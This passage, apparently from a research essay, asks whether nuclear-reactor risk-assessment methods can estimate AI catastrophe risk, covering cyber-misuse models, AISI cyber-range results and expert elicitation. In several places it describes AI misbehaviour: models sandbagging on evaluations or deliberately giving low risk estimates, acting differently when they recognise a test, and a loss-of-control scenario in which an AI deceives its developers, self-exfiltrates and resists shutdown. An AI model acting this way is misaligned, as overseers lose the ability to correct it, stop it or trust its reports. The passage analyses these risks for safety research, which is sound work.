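One model playing five expert roles provides less independent judgment than five experts would. On the ransomware questions, different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After the panelists saw the summary, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4. One model played all of SaferAI's simulated experts, so their agreement is weak evidence that their estimates are right. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking instead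 at the spread in the first round and the spread between models.

### AI systems judging the risk from AI

Using language models to estimate AI risk is circular, because the estimate comes from the kind of system being assessed. A model may misjudge what AI can do, and every copy on the panel would then make the same mistake. In the worst case, a model with goals of its own could give low estimates on purpose. Murray and colleagues raise a related problem with AI evaluations. If a system deliberately underperforms on tests, every risk estimate based on those tests will be too low.

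One reply is that language models only have to match human experts to be useful, and human experts on AI can have biases and interests too. People can also read the models' reasons, as the ransom example showed, and put the same question to models from different companies. The errors found so far don't all favor AI either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower risk estimates than SaferAI's human panel, but on the pilot questions Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the humans did.

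These replies are fairly convincing for cyberattacks, where people can compare the answers with those of a human panel and eventually with records of real attacks. They are much weaker for loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The worry there is that AI systems may be deceptive, which an analyst can't settle by asking them, and there are no past cases to check their answers against.

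### What researchers have quantified

Most of the step-by-step work concerns cyber misuse. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* divides the risk from data-destroying worms into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. GovAI surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters for the study in 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities like those in SaferAI's models, to help decide how much cyber risk is too much.

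There is less work on biological weapons. Luca Righetti has estimated how much the risk of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would rise if AI let more people do the necessary laboratory work. SaferAI is now extending its own method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

For loss of control, people have put numbers into fault trees, but they took them from published opinions instead of asking a panel about each step. Murray and colleagues believe their method would apply, since loss of control also has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. However, they note that loss of control has no baseline without AI. In the cyber models, experts estimate how much AI changes an existing rate of attacks, much as the pipe-break panelists estimated ratios to a base case. For loss of control, experts would have to estimate the rate itself. SaferAI plans to take up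 the subject later, and its researchers describe their approach to it so far as "more qualitative in nature".

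## Which conditions of the nuclear studies hold for AI catastrophe

The nuclear studies depended on several conditions besides a good method for questioning experts. Analysts had a fairly full list of the ways an accident could happen, experiments to support the judgments, and a plant that would change little during the study. Some could also test their experts on related questions. There were enough qualified people, and a regulator was waiting for the answer. Some of these conditions hold for AI misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, but fewer hold for loss of control.

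*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed many of these difficulties. Its co-authors include Murray, Wisakanto and Lohn, who developed some of the methods it criticises.

### A list of what could go wrong

A reactor's fuel melts if it produces, for long enough, more heat than the coolant carries away. Engineers designed the cooling systems, so they can work backward from a melted core to the pumps, valves and power supplies whose failure would cause it. The Lewis panel and the second Kouts committee both stressed that the resulting lists of failures were never complete. But analysts knew what kind of failure they were looking for, and ordinary operation revealed some of the gaps, as when a pipe at Surry burst without leaking first.

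AI developers have no such design to work from. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers fit billions of internal values to data instead of designing individual parts, which makes the system's behavior harder to predict. A single system can write code, give laboratory advice and deceive people, so it could contribute to many unrelated kinds of disaster.

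Workshop participants thought that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds, because a risk model that covers only some of these disasters leaves out the risk from the rest. Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 1% yearly chance of some kind of disaster. If the scenarios in a model add up to 0.6% but cover only half of the real risk, the true figure is 1.2%, which is over the limit. If they add up to 1.5%, the total is already over the limit, and the missing scenarios would only raise it. So an incomplete model can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough. Showing that a system is too dangerous still requires that the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high, which nobody has shown for AI.

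Cyber misuse comes closest to meeting this condition, because analysts can start from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' actions. Jackson and colleagues say no equivalent exists for biological weapons or loss of control.

Defenders of AI risk models can reply that an incomplete list is still useful. WASH-1400 missed sequences too, but its trees drew attention to small losses of coolant four years before Three Mile Island. This is a good reason to use AI risk models to decide where to add defenses, but it does little to justify using them to certify that a system is safe. For loss of control, an analyst could also work backward from the harm, which requires that people fail either to notice what the AI is doing or to stop it. This shortens the list, but the expert then has to estimate one probability for all the ways people could fail to notice.

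### Steps that go wrong together

Suppose a loss-of-control scenario has three steps. An AI system deceives its developers, copies itself to outside computers, and keeps running when people try to shut it down. Asked about each step separately, an expert gives it a probability of 0.1. The probability of all three depends on how the steps are related:

| Relationship between the steps | Calculation | Probability of all three |
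| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Each later step has probability 0.9 once the earlier ones have occurred | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.081 |

The second answer is 81 times the first, yet both are consistent with the expert's three separate answers. The steps could be this closely related if they had a common cause. For example, an AI that was much more capable than its developers believed might find all three easy.

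Analysts can avoid the error by asking for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, as event trees require and as SaferAI does. But the expert then has to consider what the earlier steps imply about the AI. An AI that has just fooled its developers is probably more capable than they thought, so an expert who still has an average system in mind will underestimate the probability of the next step.

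Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Estimating how the inputs are related takes a lot of work, because a model with 5 inputs has 10 pairs to estimate and a model with 10 inputs has 45. The estimates are also uncertain, and the uncertainty they add can outweigh the benefit of including them. They see this as a strong practical reason to keep models small.

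Bayesian networks are the usual remedy. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, prefer them to fault trees because they handle common causes better. But for an event with ten possible yes-or-no causes, a network needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. When evidence is sparse, the result also depends heavily on the modeller's starting assumptions. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

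Reactor analysts had the same problem with common-cause failures, and they improved their models as plant records accumulated. Analysts of cyber misuse could do the same if victims reported attacks in more detail. Dependence is a more serious problem for loss of control, because the AI's abilities and goals would affect every step. A capable system might also look for the weakest defense, which a failed pump cannot do.

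### Experiments behind the judgments

The experts on reactor accidents could use laboratory tests and physical theory, and researchers later used physical models to settle the dispute over Peach Bottom.

Without such evidence, experts can agree on a model and still reach very different estimates. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which someone catches the virus in a laboratory and safety measures then fail to contain it, but they differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

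Researchers can test some steps in AI misuse with uplift studies, for example by giving an AI system to only some of a group of novice hackers. An analyst could ask a panel to predict the result beforehand. Comparing the prediction with the result would check one step of the risk model, even though nobody can check the total risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation and consider it underexplored. They also expect that finding out what attackers can do without AI will become harder, because criminals increasingly use AI and incident reports seldom record its use. Recruited volunteers may soon be the only source of that baseline.

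To study loss of control, researchers can place AI systems in simulated companies or laboratories and watch what they do. They can run the same test a thousand times with small changes, which gives them one advantage over reactor analysts, who could not repeatedly melt down full-size power reactors.

Workshop participants raised the concern that an AI may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The nuclear experiments don't have this problem, because molten metal spreads the same way whether or not it is being observed. Touzet and colleagues also doubt that laboratory observations can establish how a system will behave elsewhere. Tests of AI systems are therefore much better evidence that an AI can do something dangerous than that it won't.

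### Estimates that expire

The final report of NUREG-1150 appeared almost three years after the date of its plant descriptions. The delay did little harm, because the plants had not changed much. Recent results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, show that AI changes much faster.

AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI tries to break into and take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 a model completed one of these ranges for the first time. The range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. By November, models were completing Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no planted way in.

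| Range | AI system | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
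| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168.

These results overstate what a member of the public could do with the models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, an expert who assumed in May that AI could take over only weakly defended networks would, by December, have had to revise every estimate based on that assumption.

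Estimates of the pace of change have also become outdated. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models then exceeded both trends. Over two years, the tasks would become 8 times as long at the first rate and 34 times as long at the second.

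The next table applies the 4.7-month rate to the time some expert studies took. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, so the last column only illustrates the problem.

| Study | Time taken | Growth in task length over that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SaferAI's ransomware scenario | 8 weeks | 1.3 times |
| Preparation by a NUREG-1150 expert | Up to 4 months | Up to 1.8 times |
| Hanford earthquake study | About 2 years | 34 times |
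| NUREG-1150, first draft to final report | 46 months | About 880 times |

The longest task in AISI's set takes a human expert 12 hours, and the best models of spring 2026 completed nearly all of the longest tasks. AISI therefore could not use the set to measure most of the growth in the last two rows.

Criminals may lack the newest models, but this gives analysts only a little more time. In 2025, models that anyone can download trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months, and AISI has since found a narrower gap.

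The best reply is to ask experts for a curve instead of a single number, as SaferAI does, so that an analyst can look up a new value when a better AI model appears. This works for misuse as long as the tests can still tell strong systems apart and attackers and defenders behave as the experts assumed. Jackson and colleagues suggest listing such assumptions with the evidence for each. Workshop participants generally wanted analysts to update a risk model when something important changes, such as a much stronger AI or a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates. For loss of control, experts have nothing to plot the curve against, because researchers have no agreed measure of how close a system is to escaping human control.

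### Whether near-term questions can test the experts

Analysts of cyber misuse could test experts on milder cases of the event they want to forecast, as the Dutch flood study did. They could ask how many ransomware attacks of a given size a government agency will record next year, and then ask about larger ones. Accurate answers about small attacks would be relevant to judging an expert's forecasts of large ones if both have similar causes, but less relevant to forecasts of an attack unlike any before it.

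Beard and colleagues doubt that near-term accuracy can be used to judge forecasts of existential risks. They accept that someone's success in predicting near-term AI milestones might be evidence of how reliable their long-term forecasts are, but see no obvious way to find out how the two are related. Even superforecasters became much less accurate when predicting events more than 12 months ahead. It is unclear whether the cause is a limit of their skill or a general problem with long-range prediction.

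*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It describes extending this approach to long-range questions as an open problem.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, but this doesn't show that short-term skill is useless. Many of the 38 questions concerned subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, which have little to do with AI. Accurate forecasters could also be better at judging long-term risk without leaning toward either high or low estimates, but the institute would need to know the true risk to find out.

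Near-term questions can settle a long-term dispute only if the two sides expect different answers to them. Suppose one theory of AI implies a 20% chance of catastrophe and another implies 0.1%. An analyst who thinks the theories are equally likely to be right would estimate the chance at about 10%. Under the first theory, some milestone has a 60% chance of happening by next year, and under the second it has a 40% chance. If the milestone happens, the odds become 3 to 2 in favor of the first theory, and the analyst's estimate rises only to 12%.

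To reach odds of 20 to 1, the analyst would need eight such results in a row. But even if the first theory is right, four in ten results should favor the second, so it would take about 37 questions on average. The questions would also have to be independent, and questions about AI milestones seldom are. If both theories gave the milestone the same probability, no number of such questions would help. The skeptical and concerned groups in the 2023 discussion were close to this situation, since even one of their best questions would have narrowed the gap between them only slightly.

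An analyst without good calibration questions could instead ask experts to rate one another, or repeat the questions later and give more weight to experts whose answers stay the same. Beard and colleagues consider peer ratings of little use for existential risk. They also point out that an expert's answer may change because the expert has learned something. This objection is especially strong for AI, where an expert who gave the same answers in 2024 and 2026 may not have kept up with the field.

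### Enough experts without a stake

The nuclear panels did not fully meet this condition either, because some members worked for the industry or for the laboratory that did much of the analysis.

There are many AI researchers, but few know enough about a particular kind of harm to estimate its probability. Workshop participants said a useful estimate requires someone who understands both AI development and the relevant field, such as virology, and that such people are rare.

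The choice of experts also affects the answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried about catastrophe. The survey can't show whether learning about the subject makes people worry or worried people are more likely to study it. If learning causes the worry, an analyst should prefer experts who know the safety research, but if worried people are more likely to study it, preferring those experts would bias the panel toward high estimates.

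Many of the best-informed people have a stake in the result. Employees of AI companies may own shares in them, and safety researchers may depend on donors who take the danger seriously. Superforecasters have less at stake, but the workshop did not settle whether they could judge how much an AI would help with one step of a cyberattack.

SSHAC's separation of proponents from evaluators is the best answer, because it does not require everyone to be neutral. An AI study could have company researchers and their critics argue before engineers, statisticians and forecasters who work for neither side. The evaluators would need several months to learn the subject, which is difficult when the estimates go out of date so quickly.

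A skilled interviewer can also get useful answers from experts who would rather not take part. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then for the properties such a disease would need. The experts then gave fairly similar answers, though one still considered the event impossible, on the grounds that the public health response would always be sufficient. All refused to be quoted because they feared for their reputations. An online survey would probably have recorded only the initial dismissals.

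### An authority that has to act

The NRC and the Department of Energy paid for most of the nuclear studies because they had decisions to make. At Yucca Mountain, the rules set the probability below which the department could ignore an event, so the volcano experts knew how their answers would matter.

Governments have started to require risk assessments from AI developers but have said little about how to do them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, and Jackson and colleagues say that nobody has agreed on what that is. California's law covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it does not specify how probable that harm may be. Companies' own thresholds mostly use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which two honest assessors could interpret differently.

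Without a numerical limit, nobody can tell how accurate an estimate has to be. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, distinguish uses that need different levels of accuracy. An insurer needs the actual probability, while an official choosing between two precautions may need to know only which risk is greater. AI risk models can probably already support some choices between precautions, because two models can produce different estimates of the total damage but the same result for which defense would prevent the most.

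Independence is another difficulty, because developers do much of the assessment themselves. The Department of Energy was in a similar position at Yucca Mountain. It wanted to build the repository and also ran the expert panels, but it needed a license from the NRC, whose staff reviewed the work. Touzet and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Workshop participants added that no organization should sell services to a developer and later audit it.

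This condition is the easiest to meet, because a government could do it by passing a law. Meeting it would help most with misuse, where a regulator could require specific safeguards. For loss of control, a regulator would have to act on estimates with much weaker support, and probably before the system's release, because no authority can recall every copy of a model once people have downloaded it.

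### Disagreement about a single future

The risk of AI catastrophe is in one respect easier to assess than the risk at Yucca Mountain. Most experts give the chance of an AI catastrophe this century in whole percentages, not millionths, so their estimates don't depend on the far end of a fitted curve. Analysts can also check whether an expert is well calibrated at such probabilities, which is impractical at 1 in a million. If an expert gives each of 100 unrelated events a 5% chance and 20 of them happen instead of about five, the expert is clearly miscalibrated.

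The main difficulty is that experts disagree about something that can happen only once. In the 2023 discussion, the skeptics' final estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. If no catastrophe happens by then, an outcome the skeptics considered 99.88% likely and the concerned group 80% likely, nearly eighty years of evidence will mildly favor the skeptics, by a factor of only 1.25. A catastrophe would favor the concerned group by a factor of about 167, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

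Reactor analysts may also wait a long time for evidence, but there are hundreds of reactors, and investigators can learn from an accident at one before a similar accident happens at another. Analysts can then use the findings to improve the estimate for the rest.

Averaging does not resolve the disagreement either. The arithmetic mean of the two groups' estimates is about 10% and the geometric mean is about 1.5%, and neither matches either group's view. An AI analyst could instead keep the two views apart, as the Peach Bottom analysts did in their simulations, and calculate the risk once under each group's assumptions and publish both results. The results would be far apart, but readers could see which assumptions led to each.
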